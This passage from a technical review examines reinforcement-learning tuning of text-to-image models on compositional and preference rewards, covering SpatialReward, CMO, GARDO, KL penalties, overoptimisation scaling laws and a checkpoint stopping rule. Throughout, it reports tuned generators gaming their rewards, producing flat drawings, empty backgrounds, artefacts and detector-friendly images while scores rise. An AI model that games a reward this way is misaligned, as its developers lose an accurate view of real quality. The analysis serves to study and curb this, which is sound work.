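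Images also score higher on these metrics when they contain the requested objects, so LOOP's gain of 0.084 on numeracy could come entirely from including more of those objects. Spatial relations improved least in absolute terms, perhaps because Stable Diffusion 2 produced few correct layouts to reinforce.

### SpatialReward: parse, detect, reason

GenEval makes it easier to separate whether objects are present from the other aspects of composition. SpatialReward, by Zhou and colleagues, is the reward that raised the position score to 0.98. It scores an image in three stages.

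First, a language model turns the prompt into a list of constraints. For "a red book to the left of two yellow vases", the list would include one red book, two yellow vases, and the book's position to the left of the vases. It can also include things the image should not show. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B for this step on about 100,000 such lists and the prompts GPT-4o wrote to match them.

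Next, specialised detectors check each object. The presence score is 1 if the detector finds the object at all and 0 otherwise. If the prompt asks for $N^*$ objects and the detector finds $\hat N$, the count score is

$$\exp(-|\hat N-N^*|),$$

so with two vases requested, two earn 1.0 and three earn 0.37. For colour, a CLIP-based classifier looks at a crop of the object, much as in GenEval. Other models estimate depth, the direction an object faces, and any lettering.

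In the last stage, Qwen2.5-VL receives the target relation, the bounding boxes of both objects and the detectors' scores. It reasons step by step and outputs a score for the relation. Zhou and colleagues added this stage because "on" can't always be distinguished from "above" using rules based on bounding boxes. The reward is the sum of the scores for the required relations minus the scores for any excluded ones.

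After tuning, the model scored 0.99 on two objects, 0.98 on position, 0.91 on colour binding and 0.86 on counting. Presence can't account for this, since including both objects every time would have raised the position score only to about 0.35. Dividing the binding score by the two-object score gives 0.92, up from 0.73. (With ImageReward, position had reached 0.70 and binding 0.77.)

GenEval and SpatialReward check colour the same way, which may inflate the binding score, though they use different object detectors. The model also improved on SpatRelBench, the same group's harder benchmark, from 0.22 to 0.43 on complex relations and from 0.36 to 0.55 on 3D relations. Its orientation score reached only 0.26, and its average aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.23.

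Zhou and colleagues then removed one component at a time and repeated the training.

| Version of the reward | GenEval | SpatRelBench | T2I-CompBench, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 95.2 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| Without exclusions | 90.5 | 25.9 | 45.9 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 94.2 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| Without detectors | 70.3 | 21.6 | 39.2 |

Without the detectors, the tuned model barely beat the base model's GenEval score of 67. Removing the reasoning stage hardly changed the GenEval score, presumably because GenEval checks positions with a simple rule about box centres, but it lowered the SpatRelBench score by nine points. The full version scores 37.1 on SpatRelBench in these ablations but 0.42 in the paper's main results, an unexplained discrepancy.

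### A vision-language model on its own

Zhou and colleagues' run with plain Qwen2.5-VL as the reward is consistent with the detectors being important. It cut the two-object score from 0.79 to 0.58 and lowered the counting, position and binding scores too, but the score for complex relations on SpatRelBench rose from 0.22 to 0.30.

One suggested weakness of vision-language models is poor localisation. *Getting Space Right* (2026) describes a case in which such a model struggles to locate a tree and an umbrella and to judge which is nearer, while detectors provide both facts precisely. It also notes that detectors with fixed rules fail on complicated relations in open-ended prompts, so it combines detectors with a vision-language model, as SpatialReward does.

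Poor localisation would explain why position didn't improve, but not why whole objects went missing, since it is easy to judge whether an object is present. Noisy or coarse scores are a more likely cause. If Qwen2.5-VL gives nearly the same rating to most images of a prompt, Flow-GRPO's normalisation will magnify the small differences that remain, even if they are meaningless. Zhou and colleagues don't report the ratings needed to check this.

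The result applies to one general model used in one way. UnifiedReward is also a vision-language model, but its developers trained it to judge images, and it improved all four of these scores without any detectors. On counting it beat SpatialReward, 0.90 to 0.86. A model without such training may also work if the score is computed differently. *Read It Back* (2026) scores an image by the probability that a pretrained multimodal model assigns to the prompt given the image. The paper's sample images show better counts, colours and relations than the untuned generator's. In one, a toy car sits on modelling clay, as the prompt requested.

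### Gains under a different judge

A detector reward, like any other, could teach the generator to raise the detector's score without improving the composition. The best check of this comes from human labellers in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*. The paper examined a public Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model that Flow-GRPO's developers had tuned on GenEval's checker, which raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. It used 398 new prompts, of which 258 combined familiar objects in harder ways and 140 named everyday objects that the reward's detector can't recognize. The labellers judged the images without knowing which model had made them.

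On prompts that specify a position, people judged a single image from the tuned model correct 92% of the time. Given eight images from the base model, they found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts.

The same study also shows that detectors overstate such improvements. It compared one image from the tuned model with the best of 16 from the base model, chosen by a vision-language model. Human raters put the tuned model 5.5 points ahead, while a detector-based judge gave it almost twice that lead on the same images. The judge used a different detector from the one in the reward, but it also marked more of the base model's correct images as wrong than of the tuned model's. Tuning had apparently made objects easier to detect as well as placing them correctly.

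One can also take learned detectors out of the reward altogether. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, used prompts about coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background, which ordinary code can check from the pixels. The program finds connected regions of each colour, classifies their outlines and compares their coordinates. For "left of", the partial credit is

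$$q=\min\big(1,\max(0,\delta/m)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is how far the first group's centre lies to the left of the second's and $m$ is the required margin. The credit grows as a shape moves in the right direction, so the model gets some guidance before it ever succeeds.

Tuning on these rewards raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 2.8% to 28.3% on the group's benchmark, which requires an image to meet every constraint in its prompt. Training only on easy tasks also helped with harder ones. The gains in counting and position carried over to natural prompts. The reward contained no learned detector, so the model can't have gained these skills by exploiting a detector's quirks. Li and colleagues don't list attribute binding among the gains that carried over.

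### Easy requirements crowding out hard ones

A reward that checks each requirement separately still has to combine the checks. If it adds them up, a model can raise its reward by meeting the easy requirements more reliably while still failing the hard ones. Including an object is usually easier than getting its colour or number right, so a sum of accurate checks can reproduce part of the problem that a bag-of-words reward causes.

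Wi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, found that a prompt's requirements also compete with each other. In one example, images that got a grey colour right often left out the spider or the hammers that the prompt also asked for. Longer prompts had a larger share of conflicting requirement pairs, both for the base model and for one tuned with Flow-GRPO.

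Their method, CMO, gives more weight to requirements that are hard to meet together with the rest. For each prompt it generates 16 images and scores every requirement in every image. It then computes the correlation $C_{k,l}$ between requirements $k$ and $l$ across those images, and averages the correlations of each requirement with the other $K-1$:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\neq k}C_{k,l},\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{1-\alpha_k}}{\sum_n e^{1-\alpha_n}}.$$

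Here $w_k$ is the weight of requirement $k$ in the advantage. CMO normalises each requirement's scores separately before it applies the weights.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a book and a vase tend to appear together (correlation 0.6) and that images containing them tend to have the wrong number of vases (correlation −0.4 between the count and each object). Then $\alpha$ is 0.1 for each object and −0.4 for the count, so the count gets 45% of the weight and each object gets 27%, instead of all three getting a third.

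A requirement that scores the same in all 16 images has no defined correlation, and CMO gives it the lowest weight. This makes sense for an object that is always there. A requirement that the model never meets also gets the lowest weight, but a higher weight wouldn't help, because no image does better on that requirement and could be reinforced.

The ablation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium used ConceptMix, a benchmark with two to eight requirements per prompt, and measured the share of images that met all of them. The base model scored 26.7%. Training with separate rewards on existing prompts gave 27.1%, and adding new prompts about single attributes and combinations of requirements raised this to 35.3%. Adding the correlation weights raised it to 39.1%. Crowding out is therefore worth correcting, but the new prompts added about twice as much as the weights did.

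CMO also provides a test in which the reward and the metric use different models. Its reward finds objects with SAM 3, a segmentation model, and classifies attributes with a version of CLIP, whereas T2I-CompBench uses BLIP-VQA and UniDet. Tuning still raised scores from 0.793 to 0.869 on colour, from 0.291 to 0.548 on spatial relations and from 0.590 to 0.720 on numeracy. Missing objects affect these scores too, but before tuning the model already included both objects in about four-fifths of GenEval's two-object images, so including them more often could explain only a small part of the near-doubling in the spatial score.

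### Empty backgrounds and flat drawings

Models tuned on GenEval's checker can get the objects right and still produce worse pictures. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward, using a second network that predicts the final reward at each denoising step. The GenEval score rose from 0.20 to 0.98. The starting score was low because they switched off guidance, a standard sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. The tuned model's images contained the requested objects, but backgrounds became simple or disappeared, and the same structures turned up repeatedly. These changes could begin very early in training.

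The checker probably passes pictures with plain backgrounds more often, since a reward unaffected by backgrounds would not train the model to remove them. This could be either because the detector finds objects more easily without clutter or because simple pictures have fewer mistakes. Both would push the model towards plain pictures, but only the first is a flaw in the detector.

Liang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding HPS as a second reward, which brought back richer scenes while keeping the objects, but the shortcuts returned with enough further training. Extra rewards also slow progress on composition. When they trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together for the same number of iterations, the GenEval score reached 0.92. With ordinary GRPO, it reached only 0.77 instead of 0.96.

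Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the damage. In *GDRO*, they tuned FLUX.1-dev on GenEval's checker with Flow-GRPO and with their own method, also called GDRO, which learns from groups of images generated in advance. They describe images from the most heavily tuned Flow-GRPO model as almost flat drawings. GenEval's prompts specify "a photo of" something, so a flat drawing doesn't match the prompt, but the checker doesn't test for this.

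They had UnifiedReward rate the images for coherence and style on a scale from 1 to 5, and defined a corrected score

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r\,(\hat u-3)+0.2,$$

where $r$ is the GenEval score and $\hat u$ the average of the two ratings.

| Model | GenEval | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.618 | 3.62 | 3.24 | 0.465 |
| Flow-GRPO, 680 steps | 0.852 | 3.53 | 3.11 | 0.476 |
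| Flow-GRPO, 920 steps | 0.893 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 0.464 |
| GDRO, 700 steps | 0.852 | 3.57 | 3.16 | 0.515 |

Between steps 680 and 920, Flow-GRPO's GenEval score kept rising while its corrected score fell back to the base model's level. Wang and colleagues treat the peak of the corrected score as the start of hacking.

That turning point depends on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting 3 makes the corrected score very sensitive to small drops in the ratings. If 2 were subtracted instead, the score would rise throughout, from 1.08 for the base model to 1.33 and then 1.36. GDRO's advantage over Flow-GRPO at the same GenEval score doesn't depend on the constant, because GDRO's ratings are higher, but the ratings differ by only about 0.05 on a five-point scale.

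There are no human ratings of the GenEval images. The paper's user study covers a different task, in which the reward was how well software could read the text in the image. Participants picked the untuned model's images as the best in quality 33% of the time and the most heavily tuned Flow-GRPO model's images 8% of the time. They mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between the tuned models.

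### A reward against artefacts

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compared a detector reward and a preference reward on the same generator, Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text, so the results may not carry over fully to diffusion models. The detector reward led to simple scenes centred on the objects and lower scores for aesthetics and human preference. Tuning on HPS, the preference reward, did the reverse, making colours vivid and oversaturated and clearly lowering scores for composition and prompt consistency.

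That drop is some of the most direct evidence that a preference reward can make composition worse. However, the scores don't distinguish missing objects from misplaced ones, and the detector may simply be less accurate on oversaturated images.

The artefacts common to both rewards included duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards failed to prevent them, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts for the same prompt. For each pair, a reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. The detector reward, based on Grounding DINO, averaged 0.58 and HPS averaged 0.53, both close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, while ImageReward averaged 0.68. The detector reward tied on 143 of the 202 pairs. A detector can still recognise a racket with a bent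 frame as a racket, so the reward does not discourage the defect.

The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, reached 0.80. It scores an image by the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unintended artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images.

Adding ArtifactReward to the detector reward raised realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.41 to 0.56, and consistency with the prompt from 0.29 to 0.32. With HPS, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 but consistency only from 0.296 to 0.300, so reducing artefacts did little to make the images match their prompts better.

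## Experiments on KL penalties and early stopping

KL penalties usually keep images looking more natural during tuning. It is much less clear whether they protect binding, counting and spatial relations, because the experiments with preference models as rewards did not measure these separately. The best evidence comes from experiments with other rewards. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text, and the model's overall GenEval score fell only without the KL penalty. When the reward was for correct compositions instead, the same penalty slowed the model's progress.

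### One green rabbit

Fan and colleagues tested the KL penalty in DPOK on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", with ImageReward as the reward. Without the penalty, the tuned model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the model had high average ImageReward and aesthetic scores over 50 images.

These scores measure reward and image quality. The base model's typical mistake on this prompt was to put the green in the background, but Fan and colleagues don't report how often each version did that. The prompt also names only one object, so the experiment can't test whether a model swaps colours between objects. It therefore supports a claim about image quality but provides little evidence about composition.

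Fan and colleagues also varied the strength of a similar penalty in supervised tuning, where the model trains on a fixed set of images from the base model, weighted by reward. This penalty grows with the distance between the tuned and base models' predictions of the clean image. At high strengths it reduced the over-saturation but significantly lowered the ImageReward score, and they describe a trade-off between image quality and the match with the prompt. For this prompt, matching mostly means that the rabbit is green, so a strong penalty may have reduced the model's gain in attribute binding.

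### Forty-five animals and a reward that ignores the prompt

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, ran a clearer test. PRDP stands for proximal reward difference prediction. The method generates two images $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt and trains the model towards

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\text{base}}(a)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(b)}{p_{\text{base}}(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta},$$

where the probabilities are those of the whole denoising paths. The KL-regularised optimum satisfies this equation for every pair, so a model that fits it perfectly has reached the optimum. The coefficient $\beta$ is part of the target, which makes it easy to compare strong and weak penalties under one algorithm.

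Deng and colleagues used 45 common animal names as prompts and the LAION aesthetic score, which doesn't depend on the prompt, as the reward. They trained for 250 epochs, with 512 scored images in each. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, eventually drew similar images for all the animals. PRDP with $\beta=0.1$ did the same and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With $\beta=10$, PRDP still improved the aesthetic score substantially, and its images still matched their prompts. They checked this with HPSv2 and PickScore, which they had not used for training.

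Here the penalty protected composition, at least in the basic sense that a prompt for a zebra still produced a zebra. But the penalty was the only part of the objective that depended on the prompt. A CLIP or preference reward also depends on the prompt, so it would itself discourage the model from leaving out the zebra.

The experiment may be a better analogy for binding. If a reward doesn't depend on which colour goes with which object, only the penalty keeps the model close to the base model's pairings, much as only the penalty kept it generating the right animal here. The analogy isn't exact, because the aesthetic score was higher for one kind of picture whatever the prompt, while this reward would be the same for correct and swapped colours.

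The values of $\beta$ do not carry over to other methods. PRDP's derivation sums the log-ratios of the 50 denoising steps, but the published code averages them, so a setting of 10 in the code corresponds to at most 0.2 in the formula.

A tuned model can also stop following its prompts for reasons other than a missing KL penalty. When Deng and colleagues tuned on HPSv2 with more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO produced irrelevant pictures or plain noise. Its HPSv2 score on training prompts fell from the base model's 0.2685 to 0.2464, while PRDP's rose to 0.3175. PRDP used a $\beta$ of only $3\times10^{-6}$ in that run, so its KL penalty probably had little to do with the difference. Deng and colleagues think the cause was reward normalisation. Each prompt came up only about five times, too few for DDPO to estimate a separate average reward for it. DDPO also became unstable when they switched off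 per-prompt normalisation in a run with 45 prompts.

### Good results without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, DDPO reached higher ImageReward scores than DPOK, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Black and colleagues also trained one model for all of DPOK's prompts, used a learning rate 30 times as high, and took DPOK's figures from the published paper. One would also expect a higher reward after removing a penalty that competes with it.

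Gupta and colleagues left the KL penalty out of LOOP, partly because, they say, Black and colleagues had shown that it made no empirical difference to final performance. Black and colleagues' DDPO paper contains no such experiment, since none of its runs uses a KL penalty. It refers readers to DPOK for a study of the question, and mentions a suggestion from language-model research that such penalties may be equivalent to early stopping. Gupta and colleagues also say that the penalty had little practical benefit in their own experiments, but the ablations they describe concern clipping and how the baseline is calculated.

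Their runs used PPO's clipping as a restraint instead of a KL penalty, and improved every T2I-CompBench score they trained on. Without clipping, the colour, shape and texture scores improved at first, then became less stable and ended lower. Clipping helped composition here, although the same scores served as both the reward and the measure of composition.

Variety can also differ a lot between methods without a KL penalty. On the aesthetic reward, Gupta and colleagues compared DDPO's and LOOP's pictures of four animals. DDPO's were the least varied for every animal, while LOOP with four images per prompt had both a higher reward and high variety.

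### How the true reward changes with distance

The suggestion about early stopping comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to track the true quality of a language model's answers throughout tuning, but this would have taken too many human judgements. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then tuned a language model on each smaller reward model, tracking both that model's score and the gold reward.

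The gold reward rose and then fell, while the score being optimised (the proxy reward) went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative $a-b\log d-b$ to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$. The gold reward is back at its starting value when $\log d=a/b$, which is at $e\,d^*$. In terms of KL divergence, a run loses everything it gained once it has gone about 7.4 times as far as the peak.

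Gao and colleagues then repeated the tuning with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL distance, the penalised models had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones but about the same gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward only by making the model settle closer to its starting point, and stopping an unpenalised run early would have the same effect. The researchers caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noticed that PPO's limit on each update seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than an explicit KL penalty did, but could not explain why.

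The rise and fall in quality seems fairly general, at least for language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. It also reports that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features, such as the length of an answer. If image generators behave similarly, tuning with a tight penalty might produce easy changes, such as glossier surfaces or an extra object, before it improves binding, but this needs testing.

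There are two problems with applying Gao and colleagues' result to composition. First, their gold reward is a single number, so it has a single peak. An image generator could keep improving at object presence after binding has started to get worse, in which case the best stopping point depends on how much the developer cares about each. Second, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare different optimisation methods, because some methods move much further from the initial model than others for the same improvement. A KL distance that is safe with one tuning method may therefore be too large with another.

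### Flow-GRPO with and without a penalty

He and colleagues, who propose a method called GARDO, provide the most useful comparison for image generators because they report GenEval scores. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using either the accuracy of rendered text or GenEval's own checker as the reward. The text runs lasted 600 steps and the GenEval runs 2,000. They measure general quality with HPSv3, and diversity as the average distance between the features of images generated from the same prompt.

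| Reward | KL penalty | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | | 0.58 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| text | none | 0.92 | 0.57 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| text | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| text | GARDO | 0.92 | 0.65 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval | none | 0.61 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GenEval | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.68 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

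The rows with no penalty and with a penalty of 0.01 come from runs that did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. When rewards were divided this way and there was no penalty, tuning on text lowered the GenEval score further, to 0.52.

Tuning on text without a KL penalty lowered the model's GenEval score by 0.06, and the penalty prevented this drop. The two versions differ by 0.07, more than twice the standard error of that difference from image sampling, which is about 0.015 to 0.03 depending on how similar the four images per prompt are. However, each score seems to come from one training run, and there are no scores by category.

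The fall in GenEval score may be partly due to detection errors rather than worse composition. Without a penalty, the text reward led to noisy images with blurry backgrounds, and an object detector can miss things in such images. To separate the two causes, one would need to know whether the images failed because of missing objects or because of wrong colours, counts and positions.

When GenEval was the reward, the KL penalty reduced compositional accuracy. After the same number of steps, the model scored 0.81 with the penalty and 0.94 without it. But the penalised model's images were more varied and scored far higher on HPSv3. The penalty limited useful changes in layout as well as harmful changes in texture.

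He and colleagues give category scores for counting. They trained the models on prompts for one to nine objects and also tested them on ten and eleven.

| KL penalty | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| none | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Counting improved steadily on the numbers used in training as the KL penalty got weaker. Reducing the penalty from 0.01 to zero added 21 points on those numbers but almost nothing on ten or eleven objects, so the extra gain was apparently specific to the training range. A developer who looked only at that range would overestimate what the unpenalised model had learned about counting.

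### Is the penalty more than a delay?

All of these comparisons are at equal numbers of training steps, when the penalised models had less reward. An unpenalised model might look just as good if it were stopped at the same reward. He et al. report one longer run that helps address this problem, using the tuning method DiffusionNFT on GenEval's checker.

| KL penalty | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
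|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.8 |
| none | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 4.23 | 11.8 |
| 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 4.87 | 13.9 |
| 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 4.55 | 13.7 |

With three times as many steps, the penalised model nearly matched the unpenalised one on GenEval, and its images still scored much higher on HPSv3. It also lost some quality as its GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, so the penalty slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it. The penalty did little to preserve diversity, which fell by more than a third with or without it.

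This suggests that a penalty can improve the trade-off between composition and quality, but it doesn't refute Gao and colleagues. In their experiments, penalised models also had a higher proxy reward for a given true quality. The comparison should use the best checkpoint from each run, but the table has only one from the unpenalised run, and an earlier one with a GenEval score around 0.85 might have looked fine. Because GenEval is the reward here, the experiment also can't show whether a penalty preserves binding when the reward doesn't account for it.

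One could test how KL penalties and early stopping affect binding errors by tuning on PickScore or CLIPScore with several penalties, saving checkpoints along each run, and comparing binding errors at equal levels of object presence. The PickScore runs by Zhou and colleagues and by Tong and colleagues come close to this design, since their penalties differ widely, but only Zhou and colleagues' runs have GenEval scores.

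### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO's scores in the tables come from applying the penalty selectively. He and colleagues start from the observation that a reward does no harm where it ranks images correctly, so only images with an undeserved high reward need restraining. To find them, GARDO compares the reward with two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. If $w_r(x)$ is the share of the batch that image $x$ beats on scorer $r$, its suspicion score is

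$$U(x)=w_{\text{reward}}(x)-\tfrac12\big(w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)+w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)\big).$$

An image that beats 90% of the batch on the reward but only 50% and 40% on the other two gets a score of 0.45. GARDO initially applies the KL penalty only to the 10% of images with the highest scores, and adjusts this share slightly during training. It also gives more credit to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt.

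With text accuracy as the reward, GARDO and the unpenalised run in the table both reached 0.92 after the same number of steps, but GARDO scored 0.65 on GenEval and the unpenalised run scored 0.57. Early stopping can't explain that difference, because the two models had equally high rewards. The selective penalty and its moving reference account for most of it, since GARDO without the extra reward for variety still scored 0.63 on GenEval, with a text accuracy of 0.91. Some of the benefit may come from ImageReward, since its scores affect which images the method penalises, and it improved composition when Zhou and colleagues used it as a reward.

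The protection wore off. After 1,400 steps, GARDO's text accuracy was 0.96 and its GenEval score had fallen to 0.60, below the base model's. One reason could be that GARDO regularly replaces the model it measures the KL distance from with the current version, at least every 100 steps. In the ideal case where each stretch of training reaches its optimum and the penalty applies to every image, $K$ stretches give

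$$p_K(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp(K\,r(x)/\beta),$$

so the effective penalty is $\beta/K$. Fourteen stretches would turn a coefficient of 0.04 into about 0.003. Real training surely falls short of this limit, but the direction is the same: each reset forgives the distance the model has already moved.

For compositional errors, the choice of the other scorers matters more. If the reward is PickScore and an image has the book on the wrong side of the vase, GARDO will flag it only if ImageReward or the aesthetic predictor ranks it noticeably lower. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, and ImageReward ranked layouts at chance in Tang and colleagues' test. Scorers that miss the same error will agree on the wrong image. An object detector would be a more useful check.

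He et al. also tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, which is closer to usual practice. They found that ordinary Flow-GRPO tended to add unnecessary or unwanted details and GARDO did better on other reward models. They don't report composition scores for these runs.

### Picking a checkpoint, or shrinking the adapter

Black and colleagues chose their checkpoints by eye, because Gao and colleagues' result suggested that a KL penalty might do no better than early stopping.

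This works when the damage is obvious. One of their experiments rewarded images for being hard to compress, and the pictures eventually turned into noise. A rise in swapped colours is much harder to see, because each picture looks fine by itself. Suppose accuracy given presence drops from 40% to 25%. In ten pictures, two or three would be correct instead of four, which nobody would notice. An 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level requires about 150 pictures with all objects present from each checkpoint, and a person or a program has to check the colours in all of them.

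Developers who tune with low-rank adapters, as in DRaFT, can also scale the adapter down after training. With original weights $W$ and a factor $s$ on the correction $BA$, each tuned layer outputs

$$Wx+s\,BAx.$$

Scaling the fine-tuning update by $s$ gives the base model at $s=0$ and the tuned model at $s=1$. For small changes, the difference between the scaled model's denoising predictions and the base model's is proportional to $s$. The KL penalty depends on the square of that difference, so halving $s$ cuts the KL divergence to roughly a quarter. One can try many values of $s$ in an afternoon without having saved intermediate checkpoints.

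Scaling down the adapter and stopping early both give a model closer to the base, but the resulting models can differ. Suppose tuning first teaches the model to include the vase and only later makes it worse at getting the colours right. An early checkpoint would then have the benefit without the damage, while scaling down the final adapter would reduce both, because the adapter holds the sum of everything the model learned. If the damage came first, an early checkpoint would have no such advantage. It is unknown whether presence usually improves before binding gets worse, so it makes sense to try both methods and measure the results.

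### A stopping rule that tracks composition

Neither the reward nor the overall binding score shows when a model starts to get worse at assigning colours, so the following rule tracks presence and accuracy given presence separately.

1. Before tuning, set aside prompts that do not appear in training, such as pairs of objects with two different colours. Include unusual pairings as well as typical ones.
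2. Generate eight images per prompt with the base model. Call a prompt a *reference prompt* if at least seven of the eight contain every object. Then generate new images for the reference prompts to measure the base model's accuracy, because the first eight have already served to select them.
3. At regular checkpoints, measure presence on all the prompts and accuracy given presence on the reference prompts.
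4. Stop when accuracy on the reference prompts has been below the base model's by more than the margin of error at two checkpoints in a row. Go back to the last checkpoint before the first of these.

On the reference prompts, the base model already drew nearly everything, so a rise in presence hardly changes which pictures count towards accuracy.

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer tunes on PickScore and has 200 reference prompts with four images each. If about 95% of these 800 images are complete, the difference in that share between two checkpoints has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

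| Step | PickScore | Presence, all prompts | Binding score, all prompts | Accuracy given presence, all prompts | Accuracy given presence, reference prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 50% | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| 200 | 22.2 | 65% | 25% | 38% | 48% |
| 400 | 22.9 | 76% | 28% | 37% | 47% |
| 600 | 23.4 | 82% | 28% | 34% | 42% |
| 800 | 23.8 | 85% | 25% | 29% | 38% |

Up to step 400, accuracy over all prompts falls from 40% to 37%, but accuracy on the reference prompts stays within a point of its starting value. The model is drawing more of the difficult pairs and hasn't become noticeably worse at colours. Accuracy on the reference prompts is six points below the base model's at step 600 and ten points below at step 800. The stopping rule ends training at step 800 and restores the checkpoint from step 400.

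A developer who followed PickScore would have continued training. One who compared the binding score before and after tuning would also have been satisfied with step 800, where the score was 25%, up from 20% before tuning. The binding score also doesn't distinguish step 400 from step 600, although by step 600 the model has begun to lose accuracy on some prompts.

The margin of five points was calculated as if the 800 images were independent, but four images of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. It is safer to estimate the margin by repeatedly sampling 200 prompts from the reference set with replacement and recalculating the difference each time.

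The same procedure works for counting and position with a few changes. For counting, the prompts should ask for different numbers, and the developer should record extra and missing copies separately. Otherwise the results could hide a model that fills the frame with vases, which will improve on "five vases" while getting worse on "two vases". For position, the base model must be right often enough for a decline to show, which rules out Stable Diffusion v1.4.

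The scorer that checks the images should have as little as possible in common with the reward. GenEval classifies colours with CLIP, so after tuning on CLIPScore, PickScore or HPSv2, it is better to ask a vision-language model from another family about the colour in a crop of each object. After tuning on ImageReward, it is better to avoid BLIP-VQA. Even an unrelated detector may do worse on glossy or painterly images, so people should also check a few hundred pictures from the base model and the chosen checkpoint without knowing which model made each one. The pictures should come from a second set of unused prompts, because picking the best of many checkpoints favours one that happened to do well on the first set.
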